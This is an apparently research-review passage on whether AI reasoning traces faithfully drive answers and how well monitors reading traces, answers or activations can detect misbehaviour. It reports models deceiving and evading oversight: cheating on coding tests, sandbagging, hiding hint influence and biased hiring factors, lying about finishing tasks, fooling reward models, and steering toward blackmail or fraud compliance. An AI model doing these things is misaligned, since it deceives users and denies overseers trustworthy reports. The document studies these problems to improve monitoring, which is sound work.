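Hand-written text can have a very large effect when it tells the model exactly what to do. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three reasoning models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 questions had one item that almost always appeared (here, Einstein). When the researchers started the trace with a reason to leave that item out, its frequency fell from over 99% of lists to 26–44% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7–14% for the two Qwen3 models.

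These questions have no correct answer, and the inserted text specifies the change the model should make. Neither is true when a sentence of general doubt is inserted into a blackmail scenario. Hao and colleagues show that a trace can control an answer, but not that the model's own reasoning normally has as much control.

An informal comparison from 2026 conflicts more directly with *Thought Branches*. The researchers edited traces in five settings, including a blackmail scenario with DeepSeek-R1. They tried inserting prepared text at random points, replacing particular phrases with prepared text, and having the model rewrite those phrases until they disappeared. Random insertion worked best in most settings, while rewriting, the only on-policy method, had little effect in any.

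Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1 on blackmail, so the difference probably comes mainly from the methods. Macar and colleagues selected on-policy sentences that expressed a particular objection. The informal study only removed words such as "leverage" and accepted whatever the model wrote instead, which was often the same plan in different words. This fits the resilience results in *Thought Branches*, where models also tended to restore their plans.

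The off-policy edits also differed, in that the informal study used direct statements, such as "I will help with this request", and could insert them repeatedly, about once every tenth of the trace. In one example, a request for help with insurance fraud, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered and refused after one edit but complied after two. A single hand-written sentence may therefore fail because the model has time to recover from it.

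Neither study separates these explanations. A better test would compare equally specific hand-written and on-policy versions of the same objection, each inserted either once or repeatedly. For now, repeated off-policy text is a reasonable way to try to steer a model, while on-policy edits are better for estimating the effect of the model's own reasoning.

Even a successful edit to the reasoning may not change the answer. The informal study examined 30 cases in which replacing phrases had failed to make a model comply with a harmful request. In 83% of them, the software did not detect the model's wording of a refusal. In the other 17%, the edited reasoning supported complying, but the model still refused in its answer.

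Models can also sometimes tell that someone has altered their text. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) inserted arguments against a model's usual preferences on harmless questions, such as whether it preferred indie or blockbuster games. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases when the inserted text was reasoning. When asked afterwards, it identified about 35% of these insertions and never disowned text it had written.

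Resisting an edit and noticing it were only loosely related. In a quarter of the cases with inserted reasoning, Claude resisted without reporting that the text was foreign. An unusual style mainly made models more likely to notice an edit, while an argument against their preferences mainly made them more likely to resist it. A researcher can't rule out resistance just by asking the model whether it noticed anything.

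Claude resisted edits to its answer less than edits to its reasoning. When Wang and colleagues inserted the opening words of the answer, Claude returned to its usual preference in at most about 20% of cases, judging by their figures. Reasoning may give a model more opportunity to reconsider. However, the researchers couldn't edit Claude's actual trace, so they placed the "reasoning" in a marked block within the visible response. The comparison might differ with a real trace.

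### Traces written under a hidden influence

Text edits can also show how something the model never mentions affects its reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave R1-Distill-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint favouring a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. They found 40 questions where the hint made the model choose the hinted answer more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they chose a trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

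They then moved the trace, one sentence at a time, into a prompt with the same question but no hint. After adding each sentence, they had the model complete the response 100 times. Because the hint was gone, any added preference for the hinted answer had to come from the transplanted text.

That preference usually grew gradually over the trace, and no single sentence accounted for most of it. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. On their account, the hint slightly changes which facts the model recalls and whether it reconsiders, and these changes accumulate. Across all the traces they collected, the model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had seen a hint. If they are right, a reader looking for one false or suspicious sentence may not find one.

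In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) repeated the transplant with the same model and 40 traces from medical questions. Half the traces came from prompts with fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong answer, and half from prompts that asserted the wrong answer without evidence. None of the traces mentioned the misleading statement. The typical trace gave the model an even chance of choosing the wrong answer after 35% of its length when the prompt included fabricated evidence, and after 72% when it included only an assertion. False evidence may alter how the model interprets a case from the start, while an assertion may matter more when the model compares the options.

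Neither experiment includes an important control, which is to transplant traces in which the model chose the same wrong answer without a hint and compare the curves. Any trace that ends in B will probably make B more likely as we transplant more of it, even if the model never saw a hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that the late rise after an assertion might just show when the model normally settles on an answer, and the same objection applies to the gradual rise in *Thought Branches*.

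The transplant also leaves out any direct effect of the hint on the answer, because the new prompt doesn't contain the hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* estimated both the direct effect and the effect through the trace in other models, and found that traces which never mentioned a hint could still carry part of its effect. When the researchers replaced such traces with three dots and left the hint in the prompt, more than 20% of answers changed in many of their tests, so the model had used the trace in those cases.

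Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants. The CVs were identical except for the names, which suggested different ethnicities and genders. Ethnicity and gender almost never appeared in the traces as factors in the decision. For each CV, the researchers grouped similar sentences from the traces and measured how much the chance of an interview changed after each kind. Sentences that raised the chance tended to appear more often for the names the model favoured.

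On average, differences in what the model wrote accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black female and white male names. This estimate comes from a regression rather than from editing the traces, and the result was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs. The estimate suggests that much of the bias passed through ordinary remarks about experience and seniority that would each look reasonable to someone reading a single trace.

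## Checking whether hidden computation was affected

An edit to the reasoning trace may not change the hidden computation behind the answer. If we rewrite the travel assistant's sum for a journey of 115 minutes and the assistant still answers 16:15, it may not have used the sum, or it may have corrected the mistake. Both would produce the same answer, so researchers change the activations as well as the words.

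### Three ways a trace can relate to an answer

A model may need its written steps to reach the answer. It may instead bypass them, writing out a sum but taking the answer from something it worked out while reading the question. The written steps and the earlier computation may also both contribute, for example when a rough early estimate and the written sum each push the model towards "yes".

The table shows what we expect in each case for the train question if the model doesn't notice and correct the change. The replacement activations come from a run on the 115-minute journey, and we alter only the tokens named in each column.

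| | Rewrite the sum in the trace | Keep the words, replace the activations at the trace | Keep the words, replace the activations at the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model needs the steps | changes to no | changes to no | stays yes |
| The model bypasses the steps | stays yes | stays yes | changes to no |
| Both contribute | changes sometimes | changes sometimes | changes sometimes |

The bottom row is the hardest to recognise. If the early estimate and the written sum are each enough to produce a "yes", changing only one of them will not alter the answer. A researcher who edits only the text will then conclude that the model bypassed its reasoning. Only changing both at once would reveal that the trace had any influence.

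### Activation patching on a small sum

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems small enough to follow by hand. In one, A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 4, so the model writes B = 6, A = 1 + 6, A = 7. In another, A = 2 + B and B = 1 + 3, so it writes B = 4, A = 2 + 4, A = 6.

To patch one token, we run the model on the problem whose answer is 7 and save its activations at every token and layer. We then run it on the problem whose answer is 6. At the "4" in "A = 2 + 4", we replace the activations at one layer with those saved from the "6" in "A = 1 + 6". The text still reads "2 + 4", but the layers above process the copied activations, and the model then writes its answer.

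If the model still answers 6, the copied activations made no difference at that layer. An answer of 8 would mean they represented the number 6, which the model then added to 2. An answer of 7 would mean they already contained the total from the other problem. Patching can therefore help identify what the activations contain as well as whether the model uses them.

The effect of a patch depends on the layer. Copying at the bottom of the stack has the same effect as typing "6" instead of "4", so a text edit is the extreme case of a patch. Copying at layer 20 leaves the token's keys and values in the layers below unchanged, so later tokens can still attend to the original 4 in those layers.

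### When the numbers appear in a controlled task

Before patching anything, Kudo and colleagues used probes to find when a model computes each number. They trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, then tested the probes on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the training set. The table gives the best accuracy at any position and layer for Qwen2.5-7B.

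| Problem | Value | Sums needed | Before the reasoning | During the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 | B | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| | A | 1 | 35.8% | 100% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3 | B | 1 | 50.5% | 100% |
| | A | 2 | 17.9% | 97.4% |
| A = 1 + B, B = 2 + C, C = 1 + 2 | C | 1 | 50.6% | 100% |
| | B | 2 | 22.6% | 100% |
| | A | 3 | 18.1% | 100% |

Before the model wrote anything, the probes found some one-step results fairly often but seldom found any that took two steps. This pattern held in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. On the two-step problem, the probes found the final answer in only 18–26% of cases before the reasoning, but in at least 93% during it. They could usually read a number a few tokens before the model wrote it. When a problem included an equation that didn't affect the answer, the probes found its result at most 44% of the time, so the model may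 not have computed it.

The patching results matched the probe results. Kudo and colleagues copied activations from one problem into another, one equation and four layers at a time. They could change the final answer by copying into the reasoning but not by copying into the question. The last few steps had the most influence, and each step depended mainly on the one before. This matches the top row of the predictions, where the model needs the steps.

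Kudo and colleagues chose tasks on which they expected the models to need the reasoning, and three worked examples in each prompt showed the models exactly which steps to write. Their probes could also have missed an early answer if the activations encoded it in a form too complicated for the probes to detect. The result is good evidence that models can work out an answer through the reasoning they write, as they appear to. It is weaker evidence about tasks the model could have answered at once, such as the additions that Dalton's Olmo models could often do before any reasoning.

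### Moving reasoning into a run without any

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* tested patching on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers ran each of the 1,319 test problems twice, once asking the model to think step by step and once asking for the answer alone. They copied the activations of a single reasoning token, at one layer, onto the last token of the answer-only prompt. They then let the model continue freely and checked whether it reached the right answer.

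| Model | With reasoning | Answer only | At least one patch works | One patch, worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.6% | 8.7% | 99.5% | 18.2–32.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.2% | 19.8% | 99.7% | 24.4–35.3% |

The 99.5% and 99.7% figures overstate how reliably patching works, because they count a problem as solved if any patch succeeds. The patches covered every other layer, so a 150-token trace in a 32-layer model allows about 2,400 attempts. The last column is more informative because it gives the chance that a typical patch works. For Llama, that chance is two to four times its accuracy without a patch, while the gain for Qwen is much smaller.

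Some of the successes did not depend on the content of the activations. When the researchers replaced each successful patch with a random vector of the same length, the model still reached the right answer in 20.7% of cases. Presumably, the model could already solve some of these problems without a patch.

The successful patches did not follow the pattern expected if they carried partial results. Patches from the numbers in the trace would then work best, and later tokens would work better than earlier ones because more of the sum is finished by then. Instead, patches from verbs in Llama succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for patches from the numbers going into a sum. Success also fell from 33.6% in the first quarter of the trace to 22.0% in the last, and Qwen showed the same decline.

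Patches from verbs and names more often made the model write out a correct solution, while patches from numbers tended to produce a short, usually wrong reply. Many successful patches may therefore have transferred something like "work through this in steps" rather than the solution. This would also explain why a patch from a trace that ended in a wrong answer could lead to a right one, since the model was trying the problem again.

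The researchers interpret their results differently, as evidence that single tokens carry enough information to solve the task. We could test the two interpretations by making the model state a number immediately after the patch, with no room to reason. Any remaining successes would have to come from what the activations already contained.

### The CoT Mediation Index

*Bypassing the Rationale* copies in the other direction, from a run without reasoning into a run with it. At each layer $\ell$, it overwrites the activations at the reasoning tokens and records the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer, $\Delta_{\text{cot},\ell}$. It then does the same to an equal number of randomly chosen tokens outside the reasoning, which gives $\Delta_{\text{ctrl},\ell}$. Both count as zero if the probability rises. The CoT Mediation Index (CMI) is

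$$\text{CMI}_\ell = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_{\text{cot},\ell} - \Delta_{\text{ctrl},\ell})}{\Delta_{\text{cot},\ell} + \Delta_{\text{ctrl},\ell}}$$

The denominator has a minimum value so that it can't become tiny, and the index is zero if the two falls combined are too small to measure reliably.

Suppose the assistant gives "yes" a probability of 0.80. Overwriting its reasoning lowers this to 0.40, a fall of 0.69 in the natural logarithm, while overwriting other tokens lowers it to 0.64, a fall of 0.22. The index is the difference between the two falls, 0.47, divided by their sum, 0.91, or about 0.5. It would be 1 if only the reasoning tokens mattered and 0 if both kinds mattered equally.

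The researchers tested eleven models on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. The table shows six of the models, with the index averaged over all layers. A layer counts as active for a question if its index is above zero.

| Model | Average index | Active layers per question |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-mini-MoE-instruct | 0.123 | 27.0% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 0.082 | 12.7% |
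| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.056 | 8.2% |
| phi-4 | 0.007 | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.000 | 0.0% |

The influence of the reasoning was usually confined to a few layers. A model's size didn't predict how strong this influence was. Phi-4 is nearly four times as large as Phi-4-mini-reasoning, but its index was less than a tenth as high. The researchers attribute this difference to the smaller model's training for reasoning. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the index was close to zero for almost every question. On GSM8K, it tended to be higher for problems that required longer calculations.

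Qwen3-4B could score zero even if it uses the reasoning it writes. The control tokens can include words from the question, and overwriting those may also do a lot of damage. A low index can therefore mean that the question mattered as much as the reasoning, as we'd expect when both contribute. Averaging over layers also gives a low score to a model that uses its reasoning heavily in one narrow band of layers.

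*Bypassing the Rationale* also warns that, by a given layer, the model may already have copied the information it uses from the reasoning to other tokens, so patching the reasoning there comes too late to have an effect. A low index at that layer is therefore consistent with a complete bypass but doesn't establish one.

The published layer maps cover only 20 questions per model, and the entries for phi-2 and Qwen3-0.6B are identical in every column, which is probably a mistake. The contrast between easy and hard maths problems is therefore more useful than any model's exact score.

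### When the test changes the mechanism

All of these methods assume that a model works the same way whether or not somebody interferes with it. Kang, Musker and colleagues at Brown University (2026) challenge this assumption in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They gave GPT-OSS 20B sums of two three-digit numbers and wrote 256 traces in a fixed format. For 111 + 435, the trace adds 400 to 111 to get 511, then writes "511 + 30 = 541" and "541 + 5 = 546".

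Researchers changed a digit in the input to one step, for example turning 511 into 611, and checked whether the model next wrote 641, which follows from the altered number, or 541, which follows from the original. Averaged over five steps, the model followed the altered number 39.3% of the time. Even when it only had to copy the total from the last addition into the sentence "So the sum is 546", it copied the altered total about half the time and gave the correct one otherwise.

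The model often noticed the errors, which weakens the usual conclusion that it depends on its written steps less than half the time. A model that has noticed an error may stop using a number it would normally have relied on. The researchers let the model continue and read 60 of the results. It openly corrected the error in 73.3% of them and carried it through to a wrong answer in 3.3%. In another 10.0%, it added an unnecessary step that brought the sum back to the right total, and in the remaining 13.3% it gave the right answer despite the faulty working.

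To test this, Kang and colleagues controlled how much attention the model gave to each earlier token during the step that adds the tens. They recorded attention patterns from 20 other sums with no errors and imposed them on the runs with altered numbers, so that the model could not shift attention away from the altered number.

| Attention during the altered run | Followed the altered number |
|---|---|
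| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Copied from runs without errors | 73.3% |
| Copied from other altered runs | 14.7% |

The bottom row shows that the model followed the altered number only when its attention pattern came from runs without errors, so imposing a pattern is not enough by itself to produce the effect. For this step, the effect measured with an ordinary text edit is therefore about a fifth, when the actual effect may be closer to three quarters.

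The effect also depended on which layer was patched. Patches in layers 5 to 19 often made the model follow the altered number, while earlier and later ones mostly left its original output unchanged. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model checks for inconsistencies in its early layers and can still adjust after an early patch, whereas a very late patch comes after the output is determined. If so, the CoT Mediation Index could miss reliance on the reasoning when the patch is in an early or very late layer.

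Interventions can also mislead in the other direction, by making an unimportant part of the model look important. Kang and colleagues cite work showing that this can happen when a patch activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use. They conclude that it may be very hard in general to establish by experiment how a model behaves without intervention.

That conclusion is right about single edits, but I would not extend it to every method. Probes don't disturb the run they read, and in Kudo's task they detected the numbers appearing during the reasoning, as the text progressed. Probes can't show that a model uses what they detect. But when their results agree with the patching results, anyone raising the objection has to explain why disturbed and undisturbed runs give evidence for the same steps.

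Freezing attention is also an intervention, so the 73.3% doesn't measure normal behaviour either. It does show that the 21.1% is a poor estimate of normal behaviour.

Subtler edits would only partly help. Kang's altered number contradicted the sum just before it. We could alter both to remove that contradiction, but the question would still contain 111 + 435, so any error in the trace would contradict part of the model's input. Editing a judgement such as "fifteen minutes is a thin margin" would give the model less evidence of a change, because the timetable doesn't settle whether the judgement is true.

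How much the objection matters also depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who plans to edit traces in a working product wants to know what happens after an edit, including any repair the model makes. Someone who wants to know whether unedited traces explain the model's answers can't assume that the same result settles that question.

### What current models can do without writing

A model can bypass its written reasoning only if it can reach the answer some other way, so it helps to know how much it can do without written reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured this in its pre-release tests of developers' models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, Taylor and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

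The clearest change is in mathematics. Without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way take such students about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of how hard the problems are for people, not how long the models spent on them.

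*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks. In September 2026, its researchers told Astra to give its answer as the first token and confirmed that it produced no hidden reasoning tokens. They compared its accuracy on 37 benchmarks, including these, with earlier results for GPT-5.5.

| Task, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit and similar arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
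| School maths (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Abstract visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28% | 92% |
| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

The researchers summarise such results as a time horizon, which is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. They put Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra got almost everything right on many of the benchmarks and the set contained few long tasks. The data alone gave 2.5 hours. This fell to about 19 minutes when the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them.

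The horizon also shrinks quickly if we require more reliability. On the same imaginary benchmarks, the tasks Astra completes 80% of the time are only about a minute and a half long. A model that can sometimes solve a 20-minute problem unaided may still benefit from writing out its reasoning on a 5-minute one.

The no-CoT time horizon is growing faster than researchers had expected. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, found that it had doubled roughly every year. Using data up to April 2026, the researchers behind the Astra estimate had predicted that it would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

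In OpenAI's November 2026 study, Jeffrey Wang, Pachocki and others link the ability with lower perplexity after pretraining and with some architecture changes. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text, so a perplexity of 10 corresponds to choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could instead make models better at controlling what their traces contain.

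According to the study, both abilities are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they will probably make more intelligent models harder to monitor through their reasoning. Developers can't easily avoid the first of these effects because lowering perplexity is one of the main aims of pretraining. draganover gathers further evidence for the link and asks every leading developer to follow OpenAI in publishing how its models' perplexity relates to their unwritten time horizon.

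### How difficulty should change the effect of an edit

If this is right, an edit to the text should matter more the harder a task is for the model to do without writing. The same problem can be hard for one model and easy for another in this sense. Llama 3.1 8B got 8.7% of GSM8K problems right without reasoning and 84.6% with it, so most of its correct answers depended on having a trace. Astra gets 97% on a similar set without one, so a trace can add at most 3 points of accuracy. An experiment on school maths in the Llama model is therefore weak evidence about how Astra uses its reasoning on the same questions.

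Several results fit the prediction. The CoT Mediation Index rose with the length of the calculation. In Kudo's problems, the models could partly anticipate one-step results but hardly any two-step ones. GPT-OSS 20B followed an altered number 39.3% of the time on three-digit addition. Scalena and colleagues changed 73% of the same model's answers to competition problems by altering half the numbers in its reasoning up to the point where it became confident. These two figures are only loosely comparable, because the studies altered different amounts of text, and the first looked at the next step while the second looked at the final answer.

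Before editing a trace, we should run each question several times without one and separate the questions the model gets right from those it gets wrong. We expect the edit to have a larger effect on the questions it gets wrong. We should also run the questions with a row of dots as long as the trace, because a model may need the extra processing rather than the words. A list of 500 counting numbers raised Astra's score on competition maths by about 12 points. If dots provide most of the benefit of a trace, rewriting the trace's sentences may have little effect, even on a hard question.

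A model may use a reasoning trace even when it doesn't need one. Hao and colleagues changed the lists of famous scientists that models wrote by adding a reason to the trace, although the models could easily have written the lists without reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) proposes several levels of necessity rather than a yes-or-no division. As its title indicates, monitoring may fail even when the model needs the trace.

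The difficulty of the edited step matters as well as the difficulty of the whole task. Kang and colleagues expect models to keep repairing errors in harder problems, because each step is much easier than the whole problem. A model working through a long proof could immediately redo an altered addition, but it would find it much harder to replace the result of several thousand tokens of search. An edit to that result is therefore more likely to affect the answer.

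## Choosing what a monitor reads: reasoning, answer or activations

The problems a monitor can catch depend on what it reads. If a monitor reads only the actions of the travel assistant that buys first-class tickets for the commission, the purchase might look like a sensible choice for a long journey. A monitor that reads the trace may find a sentence about the commission. A probe on the model's activations might flag the purchase before the model has written anything, but only if someone has trained the probe on similar purchases.

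*Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, compared three text monitors. A reasoning-only monitor read the trace and nothing else the model produced. An action-only monitor read the final answer, the tool calls and what the tools returned. The third read everything.

### Establishing what the model did

To score a monitor, we need cases where we already know what it should find. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, that use three methods to establish what the monitor should find.

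In outcome-property evaluations, the output determines whether the model did what the monitor has to detect. For example, some of the coding tasks have no honest solution, so if the model's code passes the tests, the model must have cheated.

Process evaluations use problems with hard-to-guess answers and only a few known solution methods, which experts list in advance. One physics problem asks for the speed of a muon, which a solver can find from the Lorentz factor or in two other ways. If the model gets the right speed, it almost certainly used one of these three methods, and the monitor should find that method in what it reads. A model that works out the speed without writing down its method will score badly.

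In an intervention evaluation, researchers change one thing in the input, such as adding a patient's own diagnosis to a medical question, and measure how the model's answers change. The monitor then has to determine whether that change to the input influenced the model.

### The score, with an example

The score is called g-mean squared. It multiplies the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of bad cases the monitor flags, by the true negative rate (TNR), which is the share of good cases it passes:

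$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{TPR} \times \text{TNR}$$

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 purchases, and the commission influences 100 of them. A monitor flags 80 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. Its TPR is 0.80, its TNR is 0.95, and its score is 0.76. A monitor that never flags anything would be right about 90% of the purchases but would score 0. A monitor that flags half the purchases at random would score 0.25.

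Guan and colleagues chose this score because it doesn't depend on how often a model misbehaves, so they can use it to compare models. The more common F1 score, which combines the share of bad cases flagged with the share of flags that are correct, changes with the rate of misbehavior. Our monitor has an F1 of 0.71. If the commission had influenced only 10 purchases in 1,000, the monitor's F1 would fall to about 0.24, even if it still caught the same share of bad cases and wrongly flagged the same share of good ones.

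Process evaluations have no reliable negative cases, because a model can choose the right theorem and still make an arithmetic error. Guan and colleagues therefore set the true negative rate to 1 and score only the true positive rate. A monitor that reported the right theorem in every trace would score perfectly, so they also test their monitors on traces written by hand to contain no valid route.

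### Scoring a monitor when the cause is uncertain

Intervention evaluations need a different formula, because nobody can tell which individual answers the intervention caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question with four options and a hint that favours D. Without the hint, the model guesses and picks D 25% of the time. With it, the model picks D 85% of the time. The hint has added 60 percentage points, so it must account for at least 60/85, or 71%, of the D answers. In general, if $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the rates without and with the hint, the minimum share is

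$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

The monitor's sensitivity is 1 if it flags at least 71% of the D answers. If it flags 60% of them, its sensitivity is 0.60/0.71, or 0.85.

There are also two kinds of good case, which are responses that saw the hint but didn't pick D and responses that never saw the hint. For the second kind, the researchers falsely tell the monitor that the model did see it. The monitor's instructions are then the same in both conditions, and only the model's text can give it a reason to flag. The score is

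$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\!\left(1, \frac{\text{share of D answers flagged}}{R}\right)\times\sqrt{\text{TNR}_{\text{hint}}\times \text{TNR}_{\text{no hint}}}$$

If the monitor passes 90% of the first kind and 98% of the second, it scores 0.85 × 0.94, or 0.80.

This formula can overstate a monitor's sensitivity. In Guan and colleagues' example, the model follows the hint 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so the hint causes 80 of every 85 D answers, or 94%. A monitor could miss a quarter of these and still get a perfect sensitivity score. The researchers recommend using questions where the model would seldom give the hinted answer without the hint, because the overstatement then almost disappears.

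The score can also mislead when the intervention has little effect. The researchers sampled each question 30 times with the intervention and 30 times without. If the intervention does nothing, about half the questions will still show a small increase by chance, and the monitor's score will fall because it didn't detect an influence that wasn't there. This happened in a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The score appeared to fall late in one model's training, but Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, found that the model was no longer sandbagging enough to measure. They now use 60% of the samples to check that a question shows a clear effect and the other 40% to score the monitor. With this correction, the late results in that test were too unreliable to report.

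### Reasoning against actions

GPT-5 Thinking was a much better monitor when it read only a model's reasoning than when it read only the model's actions, whether the model reasoned briefly or at length. It usually did best when it read everything.

Longer traces were generally easier to monitor. Guan and colleagues describe monitorability as generally quite low with short traces or actions alone. Developers can partly choose how much a model reasons. They can run a smaller model for longer instead of a larger one briefly. This makes the model easier to monitor but gives up a little capability and uses more computing, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax.

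A developer can also ask the model about its conduct afterwards, such as whether it relied on a hint. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, these questions helped the monitor most when the model had done little reasoning at first. Giving the monitor only the model's replies helped less than including the reasoning behind them, evidently because the models disclosed more in that reasoning.

The reasoning wasn't informative on every task. In one set of tasks, the researchers removed something the model needed, such as the chart in a question about a chart, and checked whether the model pretended to have finished the task. Some traces contained no sign of the lie, probably because such a simple lie needs no planning. Monitorability was also very low on a test of whether models sided with the user in moral disputes. Among the models tested without tools, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the hardest to monitor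 from its reasoning but comparatively easy from its answers.

A monitor that reads everything can also be fooled by the model's final response. This happened in a few cases during OpenAI's own training runs, when the response contained text that looked as if the model had written it to fool a reward model, the system that grades responses in training. A monitor that never saw the response couldn't have been fooled by it, so Guan and colleagues suggest studying whether monitors that see different information make different mistakes, and combining them if they do.

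Two features of the study make it less useful to developers. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may interpret other OpenAI models' traces more easily. The researchers also didn't adjust the monitors to raise the same number of false alarms on ordinary traffic, so the results don't show how many alarms staff would have to check.

### Hints that appear in the reasoning but not in the answer

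Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, measured how much an answer leaves out. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, each with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer the hint favoured. Young searched both the reasoning and the answer text of these responses for words related to the hint.

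| Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint | Responses | Share of the 10,506 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Every percentage is a share of the responses that gave the hinted answer. One passage in the study describes the 55.4% as a share of the cases where the reasoning mentioned the hint, but that share is 63% (5,820 of 9,222).

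By this measure, a monitor reading only the answers could find evidence of the hint in 33% of these responses, while one reading only the reasoning could find it in 88%. Reading the answers too would add just 48 more cases.

The word search probably exaggerates the gap. The typical trace was more than 4,000 tokens long, while many answers were a single letter and so omitted all of the reasoning, not just the hint. Some of the search words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", could also appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Length limits may have cut off some answers, since 6.5% of the responses hit one, though Young calculates that this could have changed the overall figures by at most about 3 points.

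The 11.8% is also uncertain because Young counted every response that gave the hinted wrong answer, and a model can make the same mistake without being influenced by the hint. Some of the unmentioned hints may therefore have had no effect. Intervention evaluations allow for this by including a condition without the hint. Young's figures can't give a false alarm rate, because they cover only cases where a monitor should have raised an alarm.

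But some of the omissions would mislead a reader. On a medical question about diabetes, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included a fact that supported option B, but the hint favoured D. The model's answer argued for D, using an explanation about diluted urine that was not in the reasoning. A monitor that read only the answer would have seen a plausible medical argument and no sign of the hint.

The share of hints mentioned only in the reasoning varied widely between models, from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. It also depended on the type of hint. Models mentioned a professor's opinion in both the reasoning and the final text 58.8% of the time, but mostly left leaked answer keys and their own supposed earlier answers out of the final text. An answer-only monitor that works for one model or one kind of influence may not work for another.

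### Probes as monitors

Activations may reveal something that the trace and the answer both leave out. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested this on models that had learned to reason from maths and science examples. Learning from these examples had weakened their earlier safety training, so they refused some harmful requests and complied with others. The researchers tried to predict whether the models would refuse or comply.

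They trained their probe on the last layer's activations at the end of a sentence in the trace, and compared it with text monitors, including general language models and classifiers built to recognise harmful text. The table shows results on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful prompts, with traces of 500 tokens. F1 here measures how well the monitor identified safe responses at one cut-off, and PR-AUC how well it ranked responses across all cut-offs. Both scores are out of 100.

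| Monitored model | F1: best text monitor | F1: probe | PR-AUC: best text monitor | PR-AUC: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-7B | 52.1 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 73.3 |
| s1.1-14B | 46.8 | 54.8 | 58.4 | 58.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 66.6 | 75.1 | 76.5 | 83.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.0 | 56.3 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 52.4 | 58.0 | 61.1 | 54.2 |

The probe had the best F1 on every model, but its lead on PR-AUC almost disappeared on the 14-billion-parameter model and both R1 models. On R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a text classifier had a higher PR-AUC. Part of the probe's advantage in F1 may therefore come from a better choice of cut-off. The probe also learned from examples of the answers that followed each model's traces, whereas the harmfulness classifiers could only detect whether the trace itself looked harmful, which is a poor guide to what the model will do next. In one example, s1.1 wrote that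 a request was illegal and that it shouldn't help, then gave the instructions anyway.

People also did worse than the probe. In a smaller test of 60 cases, seven computer science graduate students read the traces. Those who had first studied 100 labelled examples did worse than those who hadn't, apparently because they picked up on irrelevant features such as length. The probe, trained on the same 100 examples, had the highest F1.

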